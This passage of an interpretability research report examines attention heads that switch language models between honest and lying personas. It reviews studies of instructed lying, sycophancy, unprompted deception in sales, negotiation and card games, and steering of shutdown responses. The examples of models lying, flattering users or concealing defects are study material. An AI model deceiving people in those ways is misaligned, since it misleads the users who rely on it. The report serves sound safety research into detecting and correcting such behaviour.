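Patching all 12 of Yavuz's neurons flipped 10 of 11 answers in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. The four answers that didn't flip all had starting margins of at least 4.6. Flipping the others often took far fewer than 12 neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron was enough for four of the ten, while the Lion King question took eight.

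A flip rate depends on the questions as much as on the heads. A set of heads that flips 90% of the answers with starting margins below 1 and none with margins above 4 would look excellent if most questions had small margins and useless if most had large ones. A report of the flip rate should include the distribution of starting margins, and comparisons between two sets of heads should use the same questions.

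Numerical precision also matters for answers near the threshold. Yavuz ran these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds coarsely. Repeating an intervention with a different batch size changed the margin, and the largest change ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits depending on the model. The −0.5 and +0.2 in the three-head example are both within 0.5 logits of zero. Exact ties between the two answers were also common, and he didn't count them as flips. Rerunning the close cases in 32-bit precision is an easy remedy.

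*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's choice between STOP and KEEP, and counts an intervention as successful only if the preferred answer changes from KEEP to STOP and the probability of KEEP falls. The equivalent for a persona swap is to require that the logit of Yes falls and the logit of No rises. Yavuz's patches passed this kind of test, raising the new answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowering the old answer's by 3.7. Zeroing 12 neurons chosen for that purpose lowered the old answer's logit more (5.4) but raised the new answer's less (2.7), so more of the effect came from suppressing the old, correct answer.

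### Questions the search hasn't seen

Heads rank at the top partly because they matter and partly because of luck with the questions used to select them, so the flip rate usually falls on new questions. With few test questions, a small drop is hard to detect. For example, with 40 questions and a flip rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%.

Testing on new questions also distinguishes heads that carry the persona from heads that carry something about one question. In Yavuz's experiment, the effects of the subsets were almost perfectly correlated between different phrasings of the same question (0.97 to 0.98). But when he used the same neurons on a different question, with activations from that question's own first step, they typically closed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. This is unsurprising, because the neurons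 were chosen separately for each question about Simba or the Eiffel Tower. In a persona experiment, the same result would suggest that the heads don't carry the persona, which should stay the same from question to question.

One can check this earlier by selecting heads separately for each question and counting how often the same heads recur. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) did this for 32 questions. Targeted selection repeatedly chose heads from a fairly small group, whereas random selection was spread over much more of the model. The sets chosen with donor activations from other questions partly overlapped with the sets chosen with donor activations from the same question.

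Holding out a whole type of prompt is a harder test. Gupta and colleagues selected heads on three of four kinds of cue, such as a user's opinion or a fake earlier answer by the model, and tested them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81% to 98% of the flips in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, while random heads averaged 1% to 6%. The equivalent for personas is to select heads with "You are a lying assistant" and test them with differently worded instructions to lie.

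### Random heads from the same layers

Patching any heads in the middle of a model might disturb it enough to change some answers. To rule this out, a researcher patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with the same kind of replacement. Random neurons never flipped an answer in any of the three models Yavuz tested, and random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips in Gupta and colleagues' main test.

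A chosen set of heads doesn't always clearly outperform a random one. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues identified "reader" heads, which attend most strongly to the letter of the suggested option. Patching three early reader heads reversed 17 of 76 flips, while patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. If the two results are treated as independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Both sets acted mainly through the same later heads. When those later heads were held at their outputs for the cued prompt, the reader heads reversed 1 flip and the random heads 3. Heads are therefore better chosen by their measured effect than by where they attend. In the same model, a set of seven heads reversed 80% of flips that hadn't been used to select it.

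A control needs more than one random set of heads. Gupta and colleagues drew 30 random sets of seven heads in this model. The sets reversed 4% of the selection flips on average, but the most effective one reversed 29%, and a researcher who drew only that one would have greatly overestimated the typical effect.

Random heads are also a weak baseline because most heads' outputs hardly differ between the two prompts, so patching them changes little. Li and colleagues add a stronger one, the heads with the largest output vectors in the selected layers. For personas, a natural version is heads whose outputs change a lot between the personas but whose estimated effects are small.

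### Donors from other prompts

A random-heads control can't show what information the selected heads carry. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when the correct answers differed, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. Zeroing the neurons had therefore removed a fixed signal that the model relied on to answer at all, rather than information about a particular capital.

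The same control gave a less clear result on the two-step questions. When Yavuz took the donor activations from a different two-step question, they still cut the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its size, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for donors from the matching first-step question. Roughly half of the effect therefore did not depend on information about Simba. The median mismatched donor fell just short of flipping the answer, so counting only flips would have made the matched donors look far more specific than they were. These figures are rough, with wide confidence intervals (2% to 140% for mismatched donors in Qwen3-1.7B).

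For a persona swap, the best mismatched donor is persona A answering another question. If a set of heads carries only the persona, copying in their outputs from the other question should not change persona A's answer to the original one. If the answer does change, either the heads carry something about the question or the patch disrupts the model. To tell these apart, one can choose the donor question by how persona A answers it. A donor question that persona A also answers with Yes should leave the original answer unchanged unless the patch disrupts the model. A donor question that persona A answers with No will flip the original answer if the heads carry a finished answer.

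### Questions on which persona A answers No

Suppose patching a set of heads lowers the logit difference by 2.5 on every question. If persona A answers Yes with a margin of 2.0, the patch moves the logit difference to −0.5 and flips the answer to No, which looks like a change of persona. On a question where persona A answers No (−2.0) and persona B answers Yes, the same patch gives −4.5. This strengthens the No, whereas a real change of persona would have turned it into a Yes. If the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of question, this uniform shift toward No could reach a flip rate of 50%, so each kind needs its own flip rate.

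Rewording the question often provides the second kind. The Volkswagen salesman answered Yes when asked whether the rigging was an accident. If the question asks instead whether it was deliberate, he should answer No and the honest respondent should answer Yes. The shutdown experiment similarly presents each scenario twice, with the lettered options STOP and KEEP in swapped positions, so that a push towards the letter A can't be mistaken for a push towards STOP.

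Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several language models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend towards agreement. If a damaging patch makes a model fall back on this leaning, it will turn persona A's Yes into a No without using any information from persona B.

Personas can also change a model's Yes/No answers to nonsense questions. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that these answers reveal the model's earlier personas. Radmard (2025), in an online summary of the work, gives the example "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The model first answered safety questions under a prompt that made it either give dangerous advice or behave well. It then answered the nonsense questions, and its log-odds of Yes against No on individual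 questions predicted well which persona it had been given.

A head that helps produce these shifts could therefore get a large score in a persona experiment without having anything to do with honesty, sales or any other trait the personas differ in. This makes a changed Yes/No preference weak evidence of a changed opinion, and nonsense questions would be an easy addition to the test set. The result doesn't establish a uniform lean towards Yes or No, since the log-odds differed by question and Radmard selected the most revealing ones.

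The answers also influence the persona. When the researchers put the nonsense questions and their answers into a new conversation, the model's later answers on safety topics mostly shifted towards the persona that had answered the nonsense questions. In Mistral Small 24B, the shift reversed if they had removed the persona prompt before collecting the Yes/No answers. When measuring a persona gap, it is therefore better to put each question in a fresh context, because the earlier answers in a running list are also a persona cue.

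The controls fit together in one table. Persona A is the recipient throughout, and the entries are the answers to expect if one explanation is entirely correct:

| Donor, and persona A's unpatched answer | Heads carry the persona | Heads carry a finished answer | General push towards No | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona B, same question; A answers Yes | No | No | No | Yes or No |
| Persona B, same question; A answers No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes or No |
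| Persona A, another question with answer No; A answers Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes or No |
| Persona A, another question with answer Yes; A answers Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes or No |

Real heads will probably be mixtures, as Yavuz's neurons were. Including questions on which both personas agree also helps, since swapping personas shouldn't change those answers. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the most influential head Gupta and colleagues found lowered the rate of switching to the suggested answer from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy without any cue from 100% to 83%.

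### From a Yes/No choice to free text

All these tests read a single token. For short answers, that token usually predicts what the model writes. Gupta and colleagues compared the highest-scoring letter with the generated answer, and the two matched on 94% to 100% of prompts in the chat models they checked. The match was much worse for base models, which have had no chat training. One matched on only 56% of prompts because it often began with a new line. In Yavuz's experiment, 28 answers flipped by logit difference, and 26 generated answers began with the new answer. One of those 26 was "Liverpool, England", which begins with the intended wrong answer and then gives the right one. A model can also begin with "No" and then explain why the answer is yes.

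Heads found with lettered options reversed fewer flips in other formats. The seven heads in Gemma-2-2b that reversed 80% of flips between lettered options reversed only 20% when the model had to give the text of the option and the cue named no letter. On open trivia questions, scored by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues' heads reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.1% and 5.4% for the best random sets. Much of what they found thus seems to be specific to lettered options. Heads found with Yes and No could be similarly specific to that format.

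The wording of the prompt can also override an intervention. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) added personality directions to a model's activations and found that the model's forced choices changed in steps, as expected if an answer changes only when the margin reaches zero. But when the prompt described the character as an extrovert, the answers stayed extroverted at every steering strength tried.

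The margin can be a poor guide to a model's long answers. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and added the average difference between their internal states to the original model's. On multiple-choice questions, the margin between the safe and the unsafe answer fell from +25.1 to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at +19.9. The researcher notes that, judged by the margin alone, the bad behaviour was fully installed. But when the model wrote out answers to 15 questions, 9 were still safe and only 2 were clearly unsafe. The model gave 14 safe answers before the change and 12 with the random direction.

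The reverse repair worked much better. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. The researcher found these heads with real patches and a greedy search. The margin again gave a misleading picture of how the methods compared:

| Model | Multiple-choice margin | Safe written answers (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
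| Original | +25.6 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads from the original | +14.2 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned, with an instruction to be safe | +12.7 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned, with three safe examples in the prompt | +11.7 | 23 |

The instruction had a larger margin than the examples but produced fewer than half as many safe answers. The 17 heads also failed a control. In the multiple-choice screening, they raised the medical margin by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for random heads, but they also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for random heads. The numbers are small, and each comes from one run. Another language model judged the written answers, but it was not told which method had produced them.

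A confirmed flip shows that the patched heads can change which word the model prefers to start with, on questions like those tested. Testing whether they also change the rest of the answer requires a separate experiment, and the result may depend on how the researcher applies the patch. If the researcher replaces head outputs only at the answer position, the same heads run normally at every later token and still attend to persona A's instructions, so the text may drift back to persona A after the first word. Alternatively, the researcher can keep patching as the model writes, using outputs from persona B's run on the same text so far. With either method, a judge who doesn't know which answers are which needs to compare the patched answers with both personas' own answers and with answers produced under random patches.

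## What head-level experiments have found about honest, lying and other personas

No published study seems to use attribution patching to compare two personas on a Yes/No answer. Most related studies compare a model told to be honest with the same model told to lie. Only one related study chose its heads by attribution patching, and its models deceived without being told to. The others chose heads by actual patching, ablation, or the size of the change in a head's output.

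### Turning a liar's answers into true ones

Campbell and colleagues used full activation patching on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. The model judged whether simple statements were true or false. They first copied the outputs of all the heads in five neighbouring layers from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 positions. For layers 19 to 23, this raised the liar's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

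These five layers contain 320 heads. To narrow them down, Campbell and colleagues patched all but one, leaving out a different head each time, and checked the accuracy on 50 statements. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the omitted heads, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Patching just those 46 worked better than patching all 320 (83% against 64% on the full set of science statements), perhaps because some of the other heads push the answers the opposite way. However, measuring accuracy on 50 statements misses any head that shifts the answers without flipping them.

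The same 46 heads also worked on prompts and topics that played no part in choosing them. Over four lying prompts and six topics, the patched liar was right more than half the time in 20 of the 24 combinations. Campbell and colleagues also patched the other way, from the liar into the honest run. For statements about companies, the accuracies were:

| Instruction to the liar | Honest persona | Liar with 46 honest outputs | Honest persona with 46 lying outputs | Liar |
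|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be an incorrect, lying, deceitful AI | 98.4% | 72.1% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 98.4% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 98.4% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 98.4% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 0.8% |

With the "deceptive manner" prompt, patching in the honest outputs stops the lying almost completely, but patching the lying outputs into the honest persona has little effect. This fits the earlier toy model in which an answer needs two things at once. The lie needs both these 46 heads and something outside them that the honest run doesn't supply. The "manipulate" prompt is closer to the opposite case, since the lying outputs make the honest persona lie almost every time, but the honest outputs restore the truth only 60% of the time. The instruction therefore probably also affects the answer through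 other parts of the model. Patching in only one direction would have been misleading for either prompt.

Accuracies near 50% are harder to interpret, because a damaged model would score about that by guessing. On chemical elements, for example, the patch raised the first liar's accuracy from 15% to 46%. Damage can't explain an accuracy of 98%, but Campbell and colleagues report no test with random heads, so other sets of 46 heads from the same layers might have worked too.

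Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used zero ablation instead. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in one-word answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They kept only questions the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Then they searched greedily for the heads whose removal reduced lying the most. With 12 of the 1,024 heads set to zero, the model told to lie gave wrong answers about as rarely as a model asked plainly. In an example with a longer answer, the model told to lie described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it called him the founder of Amazon.

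A damaged model is unlikely to output "Canberra" by accident, so a random-head test matters less here than it would for a Yes/No answer. A bigger worry is that the 12 heads might pass on instructions in general, since a model that did not process the instruction to lie would also answer truthfully. Zeroing the heads while asking for an answer in French, for example, would help show whether they are specific to lying.

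The gradient estimate also suits this kind of search. Each greedy step tries every remaining head, so choosing 12 heads takes about 12,200 ablated runs per question. With attribution patching, each step would take one forward and one backward pass, plus a few real ablations to check the best candidates.

Yang and colleagues worked on the same model but started from the honest run. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the lying run, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each, and measured the change in the logit difference between True and False. Most heads had little or no effect, but a few in the middle layers had a large one. When they patched the top 1 to 30 heads together, the first few accounted for most of the total effect, and equal numbers of random heads had almost no effect. If the averages cover true and false statements equally, they can't contain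 the answer to any one statement, so the heads must carry information about the instruction to lie.

### Where the heads act

Patching only at the answer position would have missed nearly all of what Campbell and colleagues found. They repeated their test with the 46 heads over different stretches at the end of the prompt:

| Positions patched | Liar's accuracy on science statements |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
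| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

The largest jump comes from adding the 11th to 15th positions from the end. By a rough token count, these are the end of the user's message and the first words of the reply, which Campbell and colleagues wrote for the model.

Huan and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat format puts a few marker tokens between the question and the reply, and much of the computation that forms a lie seems to happen at these tokens. When they zeroed the MLP outputs there in the early and middle layers, the model lied much less convincingly and often told the truth. The same ablation had much less effect when the model was supposed to answer truthfully.

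They then blocked attention between particular positions to trace the route. The markers attend to the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10, and to words such as "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The result passes from the markers to the last position at around layer 13. In head-by-head tests of two layers, one head in layer 13 and one in layer 15 had the clearest effects, and most of the others hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers. In a Yes/No experiment, it may therefore help to check the attribution scores at each position before adding them up, since the markers may matter more than the persona words or the answer position.

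The heads in layers 19 to 23 of LLaMA-2-70b-chat also act well before the model writes its answer to the logits. Campbell and colleagues used direct logit attribution on each attention layer and found that most of the direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75, with almost none from layers before 40. Ranking heads by direct effect would therefore have missed all 46, whereas attribution patching could have found them.

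### What the heads change

Campbell and colleagues tested whether a model with a lying persona still represents the truth, which it would need in order to avoid it. They used probes, linear classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a head's output. They trained each probe on one persona and tested it on the other. Up to about layer 23, some probes kept an accuracy of around 90%. In later layers, many fell to very low accuracy, some to 10%. A probe that is wrong 90% of the time still separates true from false, but with the labels reversed. This suggests that with both personas the model first computes whether the statement is true, and that with the lying persona it then reverses the result.

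Yang and colleagues found that the reversal happens gradually across layers. For each persona, they computed the direction in each layer's residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two personas' directions were nearly parallel. They diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite by the late layers. Patching the liar's top heads into the honest run changed the answers and produced the same rotation. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie, since both may have a common cause.

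The rotation also appeared when the task was to state whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, so it isn't specific to lying. The heads found by comparing honest and lying personas may therefore belong to a more general mechanism for transforming an answer. Those heads might not be involved at all when two personas disagree for some other reason, such as different knowledge or loyalties.

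Yang and colleagues also looked at failed lies, trials in which the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. Along the direction that separates successful lies from honest answers, the activations in these trials were close to those of successful lies. Along a second direction, which separates successful from failed lies, they were close to those of honest answers. The instruction to lie and the act of lying therefore affect the activations in partly different ways. In a persona experiment, a patch could likewise flip the answer while leaving most of the persona's effect on the activations unchanged.

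### Do lying and flattery use the same heads?

A model can also say something false because the user believes it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared this behaviour, known as sycophancy, with lying in twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output at the last token changed between two conditions:

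$$w_h = \left\lVert \bar{o}_h^{\,B} - \bar{o}_h^{\,A} \right\rVert$$

Unlike attribution patching, this score leaves out the gradient, so it measures how much a head's output changes but not whether the change affects the answer or in which direction. Pandey reports that activation patching and attribution patching both reproduced the ranking in models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is encouraging, though the score still doesn't show the direction of a head's effect.

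Pandey mainly compares the top heads for sycophancy with the top heads for "factual lying". The sycophancy ranking comes from comparing prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user states a correct one. The factual lying ranking uses true and false statements, with no instruction to lie, so it is about recognising falsehood rather than lying. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

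Instructed lying is closer to a persona, and the results there are weaker. In seven models, the head rankings for instructed lying and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.93, but only 25% to 74% of the top heads were shared. In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 heads were shared, about 5.5 times the number expected by chance, and in Gemma-2-9B the overlap was 7 times chance. Pandey found overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance for unrelated tasks such as sentiment, so the overlap in these two models could mean only that some heads change their output a lot whenever anything in the prompt changes.

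The patching evidence for Gemma-2-2B is stronger. Pandey used exact path patching to measure how much individual connections contributed to sycophancy, factual lying and instructed lying. Across 216 connections, the effects on any two of these behaviors had a correlation of at least 0.97. The figures were similar for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

Zeroing the heads shared by sycophancy and factual lying raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed (69% and 70%). Pandey takes this to mean that the heads carry a signal that the statement is wrong, which helps the model resist the user. In contrast, removing the heads that Huan and colleagues studied made the model more truthful. Both sets of heads affect whether the model says something false, but in opposite directions, which a signed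 estimate of each head's effect would distinguish.

The accuracy check is less convincing in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy was 50% before and after. If half of the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

The same head may carry different information in two comparisons that both pick it out. Pandey also ranked heads for agreement with opinions, where no answer is factually right. Many of the top heads were the same as for factual correctness, but the direction they wrote into the residual stream was nearly perpendicular to the factual one. Overlap between two lists of heads is therefore weak evidence for a common mechanism unless someone also compares what the heads write.

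Compute limited the experiments on larger models. At 32 billion parameters and above, Pandey patched the shared heads only as a group, so their separate effects are unknown. In Llama-3.3-70B, patching the connections between heads required too much compute, but a gradient estimate of every head's effect would have been feasible. An exact sweep of the heads might also have been feasible, since Pinier and colleagues patched all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B one by one, at a single position.

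The type of intervention also mattered more in the 70-billion-parameter models. Ablating the shared heads by replacing their outputs with averages no longer showed that the model needed them, but patching in their outputs from another prompt still moved the answer. Pandey's explanation is that other heads can do the same job. If so, ablation could miss heads in a large model that would still flip the answer when patched with their outputs from the other persona.

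### Deception that nobody asked for

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used the method closest to this report's. They ranked heads by attribution patching between an honest and a deceptive continuation, then tested the top-ranked heads with real patches. They used four reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before acting: distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B.

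Merrill and Srivastava's prompts put the model in situations where it can gain by deceiving, but never tell it to deceive. It bluffs in a card game, guides someone through a maze while earning money for every instruction, recommends investments on commission, sells a used car with known defects, or negotiates a salary. They use a rule to decide whether the result counts as deceptive. The car seller, for example, has to choose between disclosing and concealing a defect. They admit that the rules aren't always a good measure of intent. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deception, even if the model made a mistake.

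Because the models sample their words at random, the same prompt sometimes leads to honesty and sometimes to deception. To find where the outcome is decided, Merrill and Srivastava cut off the reasoning after a sentence, let the model continue 50 times and counted the deceptive endings. If adding one sentence raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points, they treated it as the sentence that commits the model to deception. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of deceptive traces contained such a sentence, so the results apply only to deception with a fairly sudden turning point.

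For each turning point, they kept the text before it and compared two continuations, the deceptive sentence and an honest one. They measured the average log-probability per token of the deceptive sentence. They then computed the per-head score described earlier, replacing the logit difference with the negative of this average, and summed it over the tokens of the deceptive sentence. The deceptive run was the recipient and the honest run was the donor. A high score means that replacing a head's output with its output from the honest run should make the deceptive sentence less likely.

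They ranked the heads on examples from the card game and patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They kept the smallest set that halved the average probability per token (a geometric mean) on these examples. Then they froze the set and tested it on new card games and on the other situations. There were four controls of the same size:

- random heads from anywhere in the model;
- random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones;
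- the chosen heads, with donor outputs averaged over ten deceptive sentences from unrelated traces;
- the chosen heads, with an added push from honest towards deceptive activations.

The table shows the percentage drop in the deceptive sentence's probability per token. The first number in each pair is for new card games and the second is for the other situations. Random heads from any layer had about as little effect as random heads from the same layers.

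| Model | Chosen heads | Honest donor | Unrelated deceptive donors | Random heads, same layers | Push towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 58 / 53 | 33 / 19 | 12 / 13 | 6 / 11 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53 / 48 | 34 / 21 | 9 / 10 | 6 / 7 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 46 / 31 | 34 / 21 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75 / 77 | 67 / 69 | 25 / 31 | 21 / 51 |

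The chosen heads clearly beat random ones in every model, including in situations that weren't used to choose them. This is good evidence that attribution patching found heads that matter for these sentences, but not that it found the best ones, because Merrill and Srivastava didn't compare its ranking with an exact sweep.

The donor control makes the link to honesty less certain. In GPT-OSS-20B, donors from unrelated deceptive sentences had almost 90% of the effect of honest donors. Outside the card game, the two differed by 8 points, with standard errors of about 5 points each, so the difference could be noise. Even the push towards deception roughly halved the deceptive sentence's per-token probability there, which suggests that these heads are sensitive to almost any disturbance. The result is much clearer in the two Qwen models, where honest donors had more than twice the effect of deceptive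 ones outside the card game.

Another problem is that the measure depends on the exact wording of one sentence. Halving the probability of each token makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, but the model could still express the same decision in other words. The honest donor also has different words at each position, so some of the drop may come from patching in information about those words. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that the original sentence's activations have a built-in advantage. A useful control would be a differently worded deceptive continuation of the same text. If that donor lowered the probability as much as the honest one, the heads would be carrying the wording rather than the decision.

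In a Yes/No experiment, the logit difference avoids this problem because it compares both answers, and one-word answers leave little room for paraphrase.

Merrill and Srivastava ran one test of behaviour, in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They took the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the 32 chosen heads and added it while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. In each situation, they started from ten points where deception was likely. The share of deceptive outcomes fell in every situation, from 63% to 52% on average. They expect a stronger effect from adding the difference for longer, since the model can return to deception once the intervention stops. The drop in deceptive outcomes is far smaller than the drop in the probability of the sentence might suggest.

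In these experiments, the model has the same role in both continuations and only the outcome differs, so they don't compare two personas. This removes any difference in the wording of the prompt, which is an advantage over the studies of instructed lying. But it also means that we can't use these heads to learn how a persona description at the start of a prompt affects the answer.

### Personas other than the liar

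A liar simply reverses the true answer, and a few heads could carry that rule in the same form for every question. Most personas have no such rule. For example, when Poonia and Jain's "good student" and "sharp student" disagreed, each was right about half the time. A head that moved every answer in the same direction couldn't produce that pattern.

Poonia and Jain's results from full activation patching suggest that the model processes the persona in two stages, rather than with a single set of heads. The early MLP layers enrich the representation of the persona word, and attention in the middle layers then uses the result. A search limited to attention heads would cover only the second stage. Including MLP layers in the attribution table, at least at the persona words, would be sensible and takes no extra passes through the model.

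The salesman persona falls between these two cases, because nobody tells him to lie but his job gives him a reason to. Yang and colleagues found the same rotation in role-play prompts like this one as in instructed lying. They also trained a classifier to recognise three kinds of trial (honest, lying, and truthful despite the persona) from the path of the activations through the layers. When trained on instructed lying, it was right 68% of the time on the role-play prompts, compared with 90% on instructed-lying prompts and 33% by chance. When trained on role-play and tested on instructed lying, it was right 76% of the time. So a salesman's false answer partly resembles an instructed lie inside the model. But their head-patching experiment used only instructions to lie, so it did not test whether patching the same heads would turn the salesman's Yes into a No.

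### How far the results can be compared

All these studies found that a small share of heads has a large effect. The exact numbers aren't comparable, because each study stopped counting at a different point:

| Study | Heads | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 46 of 5,120 | Every head in five layers whose omission lowered accuracy on 50 statements |
| Huan and colleagues | 12 of 1,024 | Added heads until lying fell to the ordinary error rate |
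| Yang and colleagues | Up to 30 of 1,024 | Fixed the range in advance |
| Pandey | 13 of 208 in Gemma-2-2B | Overlap of two top-15 lists |
| Merrill and Srivastava | 8 of 1,024 to 128 of 1,536 | Doubled the set until it halved the sentence's probability per token |

The number of heads in the last row depends on the stopping rule. In the Llama model, four heads were too few and eight met the 50% target during selection, so the smallest sufficient set could have as few as five. Those eight heads fell slightly short of the target on new card games and reached only 31% in the other situations. A stricter rule would have produced a larger set.

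The studies agree a little better on depth. Campbell and colleagues' five layers are about a quarter of the way through an 80-layer model. In the 32-layer Llama model, Yang and colleagues' rotation begins at about the same relative depth, and the route that Huan and colleagues traced runs from about 30% to 45% of the way through. But Campbell and colleagues looked for individual heads only in the five layers they had already picked, so they could not have found heads elsewhere. Merrill and Srivastava don't report which layers their heads are in.

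A proper comparison would be easiest on Llama-3.1-8B. Huan and colleagues used its chat version, as did Yang and colleagues. Pandey included the model in the panel of twelve, and Merrill and Srivastava used an 8-billion-parameter Llama that was trained further from it. The head numbers therefore refer to the same parts of the network, though training may have changed what some heads do. Attribution patching on a few hundred Yes/No questions, with an honest persona and a liar, would show whether the heads in layers 13 and 15 that stood out when zeroed also rank high when their outputs are replaced with those from the other persona.

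## Whether the model contains a switch between two modes

A few heads can turn a liar's false answers into true ones, but this doesn't show that the model settles on lying in those heads. Calling them a switch is a stronger claim. It requires a small set of components that meets four conditions:

1. Replacing their outputs turns Yes into No in persona A's run and No into Yes in persona B's.
2. The same components work on questions that played no part in choosing them.
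3. The replacement changes the persona but leaves the model's other abilities alone.
4. The response has a threshold. A weak push does almost nothing, and a slightly stronger one takes the logit difference most of the way to the other persona's value.

The fourth condition has to be about the logit difference, because the answer always changes abruptly. Even if the logit difference falls steadily from +2.1 to −1.4, the answer jumps from Yes to No when the difference crosses zero.

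### Three other explanations of a flip

Alternatively, the two personas may be two points along a graded direction in the residual stream, with intermediate personas between them. Dozens of heads would each contribute a small amount along this direction, and none would have a special function. Patching enough of them would still flip the answer by moving the difference between the Yes and No logits across zero.

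Another possibility is that the persona changes only where the attention heads attend. The heads would copy whatever they attend to under both personas, so they could reliably flip an answer without carrying a general signal for either persona.

The third is damage, which may make the model fall back on a habit such as answering No. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", it worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct, began its reply with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards No on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. The prompt hadn't asked for a different persona, so a No on its own is poor evidence of one.

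A different test separates each pair of explanations:

| Pair | Test | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or graded direction | Patch in a growing fraction of the donor's output | With a switch, the logit difference stays flat and then jumps; with a graded direction, it moves steadily |
| Switch or rerouted attention | Copy only the attention patterns, then change the words at the attended positions | With rerouting, the answer follows those words; a persona signal has the same effect whatever they are |
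| Switch or damage | Patch in both directions, on questions with opposite answers | Only a switch gives the donor persona's answer every time |
| Graded direction or rerouted attention | Push along the direction while holding later attention patterns fixed | With rerouting, most of the effect disappears |
| Graded direction or damage | Push equally far the opposite way, and along random directions | With a graded direction, the opposite push has the opposite effect and random ones do little |
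| Rerouted attention or damage | Force the heads to attend to a chosen position | With rerouting, the answer matches what is at that position |

The model could also have both rerouting and a switch, since a switch could work by redirecting a few heads. The test for that pair therefore shows what the heads carry, but not whether their response has a threshold.

### Partial patches of increasing strength

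A partial patch replaces a head's output with a blend of its outputs under the two personas:

$$z(t) = z^A + t\,(z^B - z^A)$$

At $t = 0$ nothing changes, and at $t = 1$ this is an ordinary patch. Suppose a set of heads accounts for the whole persona gap of 3.5. The table compares a graded direction with a steep S-shaped curve that has its midpoint at $t = 0.5$:

| Fraction patched | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
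|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded direction | +2.10 | +1.23 | +0.35 | −0.53 | −1.40 |
| Switch | +2.10 | +2.08 | +0.35 | −1.38 | −1.40 |

The answers are Yes, Yes, Yes, No, No in both rows, but the logit differences at 0.25 and 0.75 distinguish them. Partial patches can't rule out damage, because damage has no typical curve.

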